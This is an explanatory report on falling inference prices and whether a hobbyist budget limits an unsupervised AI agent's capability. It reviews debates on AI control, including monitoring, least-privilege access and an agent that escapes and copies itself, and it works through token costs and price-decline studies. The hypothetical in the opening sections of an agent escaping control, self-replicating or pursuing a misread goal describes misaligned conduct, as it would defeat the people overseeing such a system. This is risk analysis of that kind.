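# Falling inference prices and what a hobbyist budget buys in AI agent capability

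## Why would a small budget limit what a reckless user's AI agent can do?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that pays for it. Some principals read and approve every command, while others hand over their passwords with a loosely worded goal and check back the next morning. A principal who gives an agent wide permissions and little supervision is a reckless delegator.

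Reckless delegators worry people who study AI safety, because an agent that misreads its goal, or pursues a harmful one, can get furthest where nobody is checking. One argument for staying calm about them turns on money:

1. Some principals will give their agents far more autonomy than others will.
2. The most reckless principals are mostly small and poorly funded.
3. What a principal can pay for bounds what the agent can reach.
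4. So the least cautious users do not set the level of danger.

This section examines the third premise, that a small budget limits what an agent can do, and whether that limit is loosening as AI gets cheaper. A hobbyist budget here means $20 to $200 a month, roughly what a private person might spend on AI. The upper case is $2,000 a month, for an enthusiast who spends as much on agents as on rent.

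### Capability and power

The argument that a small budget limits an AI agent makes sense only if a system's capability is distinct from its power over the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) draw that distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and expects its large effects to take decades. They argue that power is what matters for judging those effects, and define it as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but have vastly more power because they have better knowledge and tools. By the same definition, a highly capable system with no accounts, money or permissions has very little power.

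Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing without limit. They describe the fear of losing control as resting on two claims, that growing capability gives AI systems more power and that growing power ends in loss of control. People who expect superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep growing capability from bringing more power, so they try to make powerful systems safe by training them to share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from acquiring much power, using audits, monitoring, and the security rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on the power of AI systems are external to those systems, and should be, so that a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. The bank balance of the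 person an agent works for looks like a limit of this sort.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not take the last step of the four-line argument above, which is a reconstruction that borrows their distinction. They instead expect careless companies to do badly in the market, and their main example is self-driving cars: Waymo, with a strong safety culture, prospered, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which were laxer, failed. This gives some support to the idea that careless operators stay small, but it rests on a handful of firms, and Tesla, which they also class as aggressive, had not yet suffered much for it when they wrote.

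They also name two exceptions. A deployer might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy is little comfort, or a "relatively inconspicuous deployer" might lose control of an agent that escapes and copies itself. The second could easily be a hobbyist. Part of their answer is that a system has to prove itself in minor matters before anyone trusts it with major ones. That describes a hospital or a bank fairly well, but not someone alone at home with a credit card, who has no committee to convince. The premise about money is meant to cover that case.

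Critics have disputed the premise that reckless users are poor. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by the group behind the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, objects that the most aggressive actors will determine the speed of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative. On the budget argument, aggressive actors matter little if they are small, but several of the reply's examples are very large: governments, armies, AI companies, and a leading social media site that deployed an untested update to its built-in chatbot. If these are the reckless delegators, hobbyist budgets have no bearing on the danger. So even if the third premise is entirely correct, it would reassure only about small users.

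*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), a joint statement by the two camps, advises people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not to give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. A reckless user ignores this advice, so any limit on the power they give an agent has to come from outside, for example from the price of running it.

A small budget limits harm that takes sustained work, such as a long intrusion into a computer network or a fraud that requires thousands of tailored conversations. The user has to pay for a capable model, many steps, and perhaps many agents at once. Other harm costs almost nothing. An agent with the wrong permissions can delete a company's files in one short command, whatever the user's budget.

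Narayanan and Kapoor's own writing gives some reason to doubt that this limit will last. They note that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the barrier to entry, though they are writing about training models. In the AI as Normal Technology guide, they write that the high price of a personal computer once gave people years to get used to the internet before buying one, and that this buffer no longer exists with AI tools.

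### How an agent runs up a bill

The user pays for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Providers measure this use in tokens, each a word or part of one, and quote prices per million tokens.

A question to a chatbot is cheap because the model reads a short text and writes a short answer, but an agent's costs build up over many steps. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model keeps nothing between calls, so the software that runs the loop (the harness) has to resend the entire record at every step. That record includes the standing instructions, the user's request, everything the agent has written and the contents of every file or log it has opened. *TurnCost* (2026) notes that each request also includes descriptions of all the tools. The exception is the model's reasoning, which the principal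 pays for once, as output, and the harness does not resend.

Before the user types anything, the record already contains about 12,800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and about 11,400 in OpenAI's Codex, according to Park and colleagues.

Paying full price for all this rereading would make long runs absurdly expensive, so providers store the work they have done on a text and reuse it when the next request opens with the same text. They bill that part as cached input, at a small fraction of the normal price. Text that is new to the model counts as fresh input, and what the model writes counts as output, which costs the most per token. The bill for a run is then:

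**bill = fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price**

Some providers also charge extra for storing new text in the cache, and Park and colleagues include a separate term for that charge. At the prices they list, it adds a quarter to the cost of fresh input. The three-part version without this term is close enough for most purposes.

Cached input far outnumbers all the other tokens an agent uses, because the agent's record is resent at every step. Suppose an agent starts with a record of 13,000 tokens, adds 1,000 tokens to it at each step and works for 84 steps, writing 300 tokens each time. These figures are round, but the first three are close to those of real coding sessions. In one public collection that Park and colleagues analysed, the average session ran to 84 steps and 99,000 tokens. The record in this example ends at 96,000 tokens, and the model reads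 each of them as fresh input only once. But because the harness resends the record every time, the model receives about 4.6 million input tokens in all, 98% of them cached. The prices below are the ones Park and colleagues give for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, bought through Amazon's cloud with a 10% regional surcharge.

| Token type | Tokens in the session | Price per million | Cost | Share of bill |
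|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 4,482,000 | $0.11 | $0.49 | 50% |
| Fresh input | 96,000 | $2.20 | $0.21 | 22% |
| Output | 25,200 | $11.00 | $0.28 | 28% |
| Total | 4,603,200 | | $0.98 | 100% |

Real sessions look similar. In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) analyzed records of 8,058 Claude Code and Codex sessions, in which 95.6% of input tokens were cached. With cached input at a tenth of the fresh input price and output at five times the fresh input price, they estimate that cached input made up 61% of the bill, fresh input 28% and output 11%.

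Those shares depend heavily on the cache discount. The price lists that Yang and colleagues cite set cached input at between a tenth and a fortieth of the fresh price. In their experiments, cached input would account for 18 to 30% of the cost at a fortieth of the fresh price, and 90 to 95% with no discount. The headline price per million tokens is therefore a poor guide to what an agent costs to run. Experience with chatbots is not much help either. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software bugs and found that fixing one took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical conversation about code.

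A small budget limits long runs most. Each step adds to the record, and the user pays for the agent to reread that addition at every later step, so the total cost of cached input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In the worked case, doubling the session to 168 steps would multiply the bill by about 2.8. Park and colleagues report that longer sessions cost 10 to 100 times as much as shorter ones. The long, unsupervised runs that make a reckless delegator worrying are therefore also the ones that use up a small budget fastest, which is the most concrete reason to believe the third premise.

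Avoiding waste stretches a small budget only so far. On 100 programming tasks, Park and colleagues found that a bare harness with almost no instructions did about as well as Claude Code or Codex, which could easily cost twice as much. Their own techniques for trimming waste cut bills by up to 35%. Deleting old material from the agent's record, the most obvious way to save, can backfire, because text after the change no longer matches the cache and the provider charges the fresh price for it. When Yang and colleagues hid all but the latest ten tool results from two open models, with cached input at a tenth of the fresh price, the runs cost 116% and 87% more. A careful hobbyist might halve a bill, but cutting it several times over would require cheaper models.

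Spending more on a run doesn't guarantee a better result, either. Bai and colleagues had each model attempt every bug four times. On average, the most expensive attempt cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but the success rate rose only modestly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In many of the expensive failures, the model repeatedly opened and edited the same files. The extra money is better spent on a stronger model or more attempts.

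### What the money buys

Stronger models can complete longer tasks. Researchers measure this with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a model with an eight-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person a working day. The time horizon doesn't include the cost of running the model, so what a hobbyist can do with an agent depends on both the time horizon of the best model within the budget and how many tasks of that length the budget covers.

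A user can avoid per-token charges by using an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Park and colleagues ran one of these, Qwen3.8-27B, on their own machines, and their accounts list no token price for it. Somebody still has to buy or rent the hardware and pay for electricity, but this is a fixed cost that does not rise with each step. There is also no provider who can raise the price or close the account. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that nobody can control the further spread of such a model after its release.

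One way to judge whether a small budget is becoming less of a limit is to ask what $200 a month buys now that it did not buy a year or two ago. If it buys a much longer time horizon, a reckless delegator's agent can do things that were out of reach before, whatever anyone else is doing. That matters for harms that require a fixed level of capability, such as breaking into a badly defended computer.

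Tokens get cheaper for everybody, so a company that spends millions can also buy more of them, along with models that a hobbyist cannot afford. When an attacker has to get past a defender who also has agents, the ratio between their budgets may matter more than what either could do alone. A hobbyist's agent could therefore become far more capable each year without getting any closer to matching a bank's.

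## How fast does the price of a fixed level of AI capability fall?

The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given benchmark score at a given date. Researchers track it because the price per token alone doesn't account for changes in the models from year to year. Their estimates of how fast it falls range from under twofold to 900-fold a year. The best-supported figure for 2024 and 2025 is five- to tenfold, though nearly all the evidence comes from tests in which a model answers questions, and very little from tests in which an agent does a job.

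### Measuring the decline

Most studies use some version of this procedure:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it, such as the score GPT-4 got when it came out.
2. Go through all models in order of release, and keep each one that reaches the score at a lower price than every earlier model that reached it. This leaves a descending series of record-low prices.
3. Fit an exponential curve to those prices, which amounts to a straight line through their logarithms:

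**log(price) = a − b × t**

Here *t* is time in years, and the price falls by a factor of e^b each year. A tenfold annual fall means the price drops by 90% every year and halves about every 3.6 months.

The research group Epoch AI published a large set of such price series in March 2025. The one below tracks the price of matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Each price is a blended average of three parts input to one part output.

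| Date | Cheapest model scoring 33% or more | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to Phi 4, or 27-fold a year. Epoch AI's fitted curve gives 40-fold a year because it starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's. Actual prices fell in jumps, with most of the drop between February and May 2024 and almost no difference between the June and December prices. An annual rate therefore describes the decline fairly well over several years but badly over any particular few months.

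### The first estimates

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an article from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that the price of a fixed level of capability falls tenfold a year. It measured capability with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose Llama models are open-weight. In November 2021, only GPT-3 could score 42, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small Llama model could do it for $0.06, a thousandth of the price. The price of a score of 83, which GPT-4 was the first to reach, fell 62-fold in 20 months, or about twelvefold a year.

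Epoch AI then applied the procedure to six benchmarks and many score levels, and found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The slowest rate was for matching an early GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a coding test. The fastest was for matching GPT-4o on the science questions, an estimate based on four prices over seven months. The price fell about 62-fold in that time, from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December, and the 900-fold rate extrapolates that pace to a full year.

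The steepest rates depend heavily on one small model, Microsoft's Phi 4, which is the last and cheapest entry in eight of Epoch AI's ten price series for science and mathematics. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and then Gemini 2.0 Flash would have set the record for the lowest price at GPT-4o's science score, and the same fit would give a slower but still very fast decline of roughly 150-fold a year.

Both sources warn that models can do well on a benchmark because their developers trained them on it or on very similar material. Epoch AI adds that developers seem to have used knowledge of the benchmarks more since 2024, which is also the period with the fastest price falls. When Epoch AI excluded prices from before January 2024, its median price fall rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Some of the apparent fall in the price of capability therefore probably reflects higher test scores without a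 matching gain in capability. Epoch AI doubted that the fastest drops would last.

### Five- to tenfold a year

The most careful estimate comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), by a group at MIT. It uses the cheapest provider's prices from April 2024 to November 2025, taken from archived copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares models. It combines these prices with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the cost of running the whole test. This is closer to what a user pays than a price per token, because a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering, can be cheap per token but expensive per answer.

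They fitted one equation for each benchmark:

**log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + error**

The logit of a score is ln(score / (1 − score)). It stretches the scale near the top, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs at any one time. β₂ measures how the price of a given score changes over time, so that price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

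Their main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer who wants value for money would ignore it. The rest are the table's best-value models. A fall of less than 1 means the price rose.

| Benchmark | Annual fall, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Annual fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
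| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the price decline as five- to tenfold a year. At that pace, a job that costs $2,000 today would cost $200 to $400 in a year, moving it from the enthusiast's budget to the edge of the hobbyist's. Buyers get this saving only if they keep switching to the best-value models, as the last column shows. Across all models, prices fell a third to half as fast on software engineering and about two thirds as fast on the other benchmarks.

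The rate also depends heavily on the level of capability. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by their science score, the price of the highest band fell 31-fold a year and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold. Prices fall quickly for abilities that were recently new and expensive, while prices for old abilities are already near their minimum. For anyone worried about what small users can soon afford, the rate for recent abilities matters more, because small users can already afford the old ones.

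Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why they found a much slower decline than Epoch AI did. They measured the price of whole benchmark runs, which includes the extra tokens that newer models use per answer. They left out the early years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The token count probably explains less of the difference than they suggest. Epoch AI had excluded reasoning models for the same reason, and when it compared its price trends with the cost of whole evaluations, the largest gap it found was 400-fold against 200-fold. The early years don't explain much either, since Epoch AI's fastest declines came after January 2024, and most of that period falls inside the one Gundlach and colleagues studied. A slowdown after Epoch AI's data ended in February 2025 is a likelier reason. In an earlier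 analysis posted on LessWrong, using prices from mid-2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues wrote that the overall decline already seemed to be slowing. Their equation also averages over weak and strong models, and the 31-fold rate for the top band is not so far from Epoch AI's median.

### Counting failures

A cheap model that usually fails can cost more in the end than a dear one that usually succeeds. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, built this into the price. They divide the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds:

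**cost-of-pass = cost per attempt ÷ probability of a correct answer**

If an attempt costs $0.10 and works one time in five, a correct answer costs $0.50 on average. An attempt that costs $0.30 and works nine times in ten lowers that to $0.33. For each problem, Erol and colleagues took the cheapest option among ten models and a paid human expert, and tracked the average cost from May 2024 to February 2025. The cost of solving hard mathematics problems halved every few months. Gundlach and colleagues cite annual price declines from this work of 24.5-fold on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and 3.23-fold on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. Part of the gap may arise because problems that no model can solve stay at the human expert's price.

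The cost-of-pass formula assumes that somebody notices a wrong answer and tries again. Reckless delegators often don't check, so they pay for one attempt and accept the result. Their costs look lower than the cost-of-pass, but they also get less for the money.

Erol and colleagues also tested whether users could save money with techniques such as asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer. The benefit rarely justified the extra cost. Nearly all the gain came from better models, so a hobbyist can get most of it by switching models.

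### Why price tiers fall more slowly

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found much slower declines because the study followed price bands. Economy models cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, mid-tier models between $0.50 and $5, and flagships more than $5. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the mid tier, or fell about 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Flagship prices showed no clear trend, and an exponential curve explained only 3% of their variation.

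When an ability gets cheap enough, it moves to the price tier below, and newer, stronger models replace it at the old price. Prices within a tier can therefore stay nearly flat while the models in it improve. Du illustrates the mid tier with OpenAI's main line of models, which went from GPT-4 at $30 in March 2023 to GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025. That is a 15-fold fall in about two years, but the line started far above the tier's $5 ceiling. Du's half-lives describe the spending of a customer who always buys from the same tier and pays a little less each year for a much better model.

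Another of Du's measures, quality per dollar, points to a slowdown. It rose about fourfold during 2024 but only 3.5% in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues found no slowdown as abrupt in prices up to November 2025. The small gain in 2025 may partly reflect Du's quality scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and leaves the strongest models little room to show improvement.

### What drives the decline

How long prices can keep falling depends on why they are falling. Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to separate the effects of better hardware, better algorithms and shrinking profit margins. Rival providers can all offer the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run, and its price should follow technical progress fairly closely. Dividing the decline in open-weight prices by the improvement in hardware gives the contribution of better algorithms. The researchers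 attribute any further decline in closed-model prices to competition squeezing profit margins.

The tables in *The Price of Progress* are enough to reconstruct a rough version of this split. The three causes multiply to give the total, and competition here is the factor left after dividing the rate for all best-value models by the open-weight rate.

| Benchmark | Total annual fall | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition |
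|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 5.3-fold | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Algorithms and hardware together make prices fall four- to fivefold a year on both benchmarks. Competition accounts for most of the difference between the benchmarks' total rates of decline, and it is the cause least likely to last. Price cuts that come out of profit margins stop once the price reaches the cost of providing the service, as Gundlach and colleagues point out in their LessWrong post, while technical progress could continue for longer. If competition stopped lowering prices, a fixed level of capability would still get roughly 80% cheaper every year.

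The algorithmic gains come partly from getting the same quality out of smaller models. Developers train small models on the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation, and give them far more training text than people once thought worthwhile. Appenzeller noted in 2024 that a model with one billion parameters could outperform the 175-billion-parameter model of three years earlier. Developers also build mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Du gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token and so needs about 18 times less computation than if it used them all.

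Providers also make each parameter cheaper to run by storing it with fewer bits. Appenzeller expected the move from 16 bits to 4 to bring at least a fourfold improvement. The number of bits cannot fall much further, which is one reason Appenzeller thought the overall price decline might slow.

Du attributes the entire fall in costs to software and design, and none of it to hardware. That conclusion is too strong, because Du calculated the software share as whatever the other factors left unexplained, and that remainder also includes shrinking profit margins. Du's price history suggests that margins mattered. The clearest break comes in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. In early 2025, DeepSeek offered a reasoning model at $0.55, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du argues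 that no company could profitably charge so little if reasoning models were inherently expensive to run, and that much of o1's price must therefore have come from market power.

### The evidence on agents

The price of an agent's work could fall at a different rate from the price of a chatbot's answers, because most of an agent's tokens are cached input. The table shows what each estimate covers. It omits Du's rates because they aren't for a fixed level of capability.

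| Estimate | What the models had to do | Annual fall | Price halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Answer general-knowledge questions | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| Epoch AI (median) | Answer questions, solve maths problems, write short programs, chat | 50-fold | 2.1 months |
| Erol and colleagues | Solve MATH 500 problems | 24.5-fold | 2.6 months |
| Erol and colleagues | Solve AIME problems | 3.2-fold | 7.1 months |
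| Gundlach and colleagues | Answer science questions | 5.3-fold | 5.0 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Solve competition maths problems | 11.7-fold | 3.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Fix bugs in real software projects | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |

Only the last row covers agents. It is based on 21 price points for 19 models, and 13 of those points were best-value points. Its confidence interval runs from prices rising by almost half each year to prices falling 32-fold each year, and Gundlach and colleagues say the data are consistent with no progress at all. The central estimate is close to the one for science questions, which is mildly reassuring about its accuracy, but anyone who quotes "five- to tenfold a year" for agents is relying mostly on results from exam questions.

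The software figure also omits any cut in the price of cached input. Gundlach and colleagues had no historical prices for cached input, so they applied the current price to every date.

They found that in software engineering and mathematics, the best score under a tight spending cap rose about as fast as the best score at any price. In mathematics, a $0.10 run did about as well as a $1 run had done three months earlier. On science questions, however, models under a spending cap stopped improving. A small budget doesn't seem to have held anyone back much on coding, the work agents do most, though this evidence is also weak because there are few data points.

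### The price cuts of 2026

No published estimate of the annual rate covers the year since November 2025, but AI companies' price changes give some idea of it. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, the model nearly matches GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship from the same month, on agentic coding, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of Astra's price for input and output tokens. Sol's cached input costs a tenth as much as Astra's, $0.10 per million tokens against $1.

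Anthropic's cuts that autumn were mainly to the price of cached input. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, it kept Fable 5's prices for fresh input and output but cut the price of cached input by 75%, from $1 to $0.25 (TechSpot, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, cuts cached token pricing by 75%*). Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, cost 20% less than Opus 5 for fresh input and output and 60% less for cached input (Blake, 2026, *Anthropic Opus 5.5 Cuts Price but Silently Reroutes Agents*). On October 7, Anthropic halved the price of cached input for Sonnet 5.5, an existing model (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*).

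These cuts matter much more to agents than you would expect from the headline prices. The table shows the cost of the 84-step coding session from the earlier example before and after each change, again excluding the charge for storing text in the cache.

| Change | Fresh input and output | Cached input | Cost of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | no change | −75% | $6.70 to $3.34 (−50%) |
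| Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | −20% | −60% | $3.35 to $1.78 (−47%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, October cut | no change | −50% | $1.34 to $0.89 (−33%) |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol | −80% | −90% | $6.70 to $0.89 (−87%) |

The cost of a long Fable session halved even though the price of fresh input and output did not fall. *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5 With Lower Prices and Faster Output* (Levytam, 2026) reports Anthropic's figure of a 40% lower running cost than Opus 5 on typical workloads, and coding performance at the level of Fable 5.1. If that comparison holds, the price of Fable 5.1's coding ability fell from $3.34 a session to $1.78 within three weeks.

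The table assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, but in practice they don't. OpenAI measured the average cost per task on Terminal-Bench Science, a test in which agents do scientific work at a command line. *OpenAI 发布 GPT-6.1 Sol，性能媲美 Astra、费用仅为 1/5* (杨, 2026), published by the Chinese news outlet DoNews, gave the results as $5.47 for GPT-6.1 Sol, $23.80 for Astra and $23.21 for Opus 5.5. Sol cost about a quarter as much as Astra, a smaller gap than the session above would suggest. Opus 5.5 cost almost as much as Astra even though its tokens were at least 60% cheaper, so it must have used far more of them. Higher token use can entirely cancel out a fall in token prices.

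A model that "nearly matches" another also falls short of what the procedure for measuring fixed-capability prices requires, since that procedure counts only models that reach the full score. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 2.1 points below Astra at about a seventh of the cost per task. Sol therefore sharply lowered the price of a score two points below Astra's, but not the price of Astra's score itself. The gap hardly matters for most purposes, though it could for a task at the limit of what any model can do.

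Buyers of Opus 5.5 don't always get the ability they pay for. Blake reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers can redirect an agent's requests to older models, and that users may not notice unless their software checks which model answered.

Competition drove some of these cuts. Anthropic had already reduced the price of its Opus models by two thirds in November 2025, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* attributed to price pressure in the market. In July 2026 it released Opus 5, which came close to Fable 5's performance at half the token price, in response to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and to Chinese rivals, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. The October price cut for Sonnet 5.5 must reflect cheaper ways of running the model or a thinner profit margin, because the model itself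 did not change. Such changes were rare before 2026. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a company changing the price of fresh input or output for an existing closed model.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, allows a rough check on the annual rate. It came out on the same day as the Sonnet price cut, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Haiku 4.5 from a year earlier. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna has the same prices. Willison also found that the new model splits the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens, so the price of processing that text fell about eightfold.

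When Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, Willison quoted Anthropic's statement that it coded about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, a state-of-the-art model five months earlier, at a third of the cost. If Haiku 5.5 codes at least as well as Haiku 4.5, the year-old model it replaced, the price of Sonnet 4's coding ability fell from $3 per million input tokens to the equivalent of about $0.125 in 17 months. That is a 24-fold drop, or a little over ninefold a year, near the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found.

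Prices have fallen less for long agent sessions. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much when a single request exceeds 100,000 tokens, and at that higher price the same calculation gives a fall of only about threefold a year. An agent whose record grows to 96,000 tokens under the old way of counting would reach about 120,000 under the new one, and would pass the 100,000-token threshold roughly four fifths of the way through its session.

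## Why do the best agents not get cheaper to run at the same rate?

The price of any given ability has fallen, but the cost of running the best model of the day has risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running each record-holding model on their three benchmarks rose roughly 3- to 18-fold a year. They used the same data to estimate that a fixed score gets five to ten times cheaper each year.

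Reaching a given score gets cheaper each year, but reaching the highest score takes more computing each year, and that increase can outweigh the fall in price. In an illustration from Gundlach and colleagues, inference gets ten times cheaper but a 1% improvement takes 100 times as much of it, so the best model costs ten times as much to run as before.

A rising bill for frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date, seems to support the premise that a small budget limits an agent, but how strongly depends on what the extra money pays for. If agents are taking on longer jobs, an hour's worth of work may cost as little as ever, and a hobbyist can still use the best model for shorter jobs. If the same hour's worth of work now costs more, a hobbyist can hardly use the best model at all. Researchers who have looked at the data disagree about which is happening.

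### Where the extra cost comes from

Newer models are larger and write far more text per task. Toby Ord estimates in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that over seven years, the number of parameters grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. At the start of that period, the best model could only do software tasks that take a person a few seconds. Efficiency gains have offset much of the resulting growth in computing, but nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly how much.

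Reasoning models run up the highest bills. Gundlach and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Longer agent sessions also raise costs, and companies have added premium tiers, such as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched at twice the token price of its Opus models.

Ord expects reasoning to keep getting longer. Developers improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many problems and rewards the successful attempts. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two curves that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, on a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. At that rate, matching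 the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times as much training. Such increases were practical while this kind of training was tiny, but Ord thinks they will soon become impractical, which leaves longer reasoning as the main way to improve. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but each customer pays for inference every time.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that harder tasks often need more steps, and that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer output. But it questions the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes of its charts, there are only a few data points, and better training methods since o1 have probably improved the returns. The evidence for a permanent shift towards longer reasoning is therefore fairly thin.

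### How much of the progress came from spending more

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement in benchmark scores was associated with higher spending. They measured how fast scores rose over time, first without adjusting for the cost of running the benchmark and then holding it constant. The table gives their results for the best-value models. Gains are in logits, the stretched version of the score described earlier, and the last column shows how much the gain falls when cost is held constant.

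| Benchmark | Yearly gain | Yearly gain at constant cost | Share of the gain that went with spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| Software engineering | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| Competition mathematics | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

Higher spending accompanied about half the progress on science questions but much less of the progress on coding and mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that coding and mathematics gained more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

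These results are less certain than the percentages suggest. The software figures rest on 13 price points, and the uncertainty in the yearly gain is larger than the difference between the two columns. The science result also depends on which models are included. Among the seven models that set a new record on the science questions, the yearly gain was 1.00 whether or not cost was held constant. With so few models, the effect of spending more is hard to separate from the effect of time passing.

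Longer tasks can't explain the rising cost of running these benchmarks, since every model answers the same questions. The cost has therefore risen relative to what a person would charge to answer them. That increase is the worrying kind for a small buyer, at least on exam questions between 2024 and 2025, when reasoning models first arrived.

### Ord's case that agents cost more per hour of work

For agents, Ord asks what they cost per hour of the human work they replace:

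**hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon ÷ length of the time horizon**

If agents can do tasks three times as long each year and the cost of those tasks also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster, the agents get less competitive with people even as they become more capable.

The data come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and measures their time horizons. METR lets an agent keep working until more computing stops helping, so its total spending on a model can be far more than the model needed. Ord instead used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which plots the time horizon an agent reaches against the money it can spend. The argument goes as follows:

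1. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so every line of constant hourly cost is a straight diagonal. Lines further to the left represent cheaper work.
2. People follow one of these lines quite closely, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task.
3. An agent's curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The diagonal that just touches the curve gives the agent's lowest hourly cost, and Ord calls the point where they touch the sweet spot.
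4. Beyond the sweet spot, each extra dollar adds less. Ord places the saturation point where a 10% increase in spending adds only 1% to the time horizon.
5. Across models, longer horizons go with higher hourly costs at both points. The newest horizons may therefore be available only at impractical prices.

| Agent or person | Where on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
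| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| Sonnet 3.5 (Anthropic) | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
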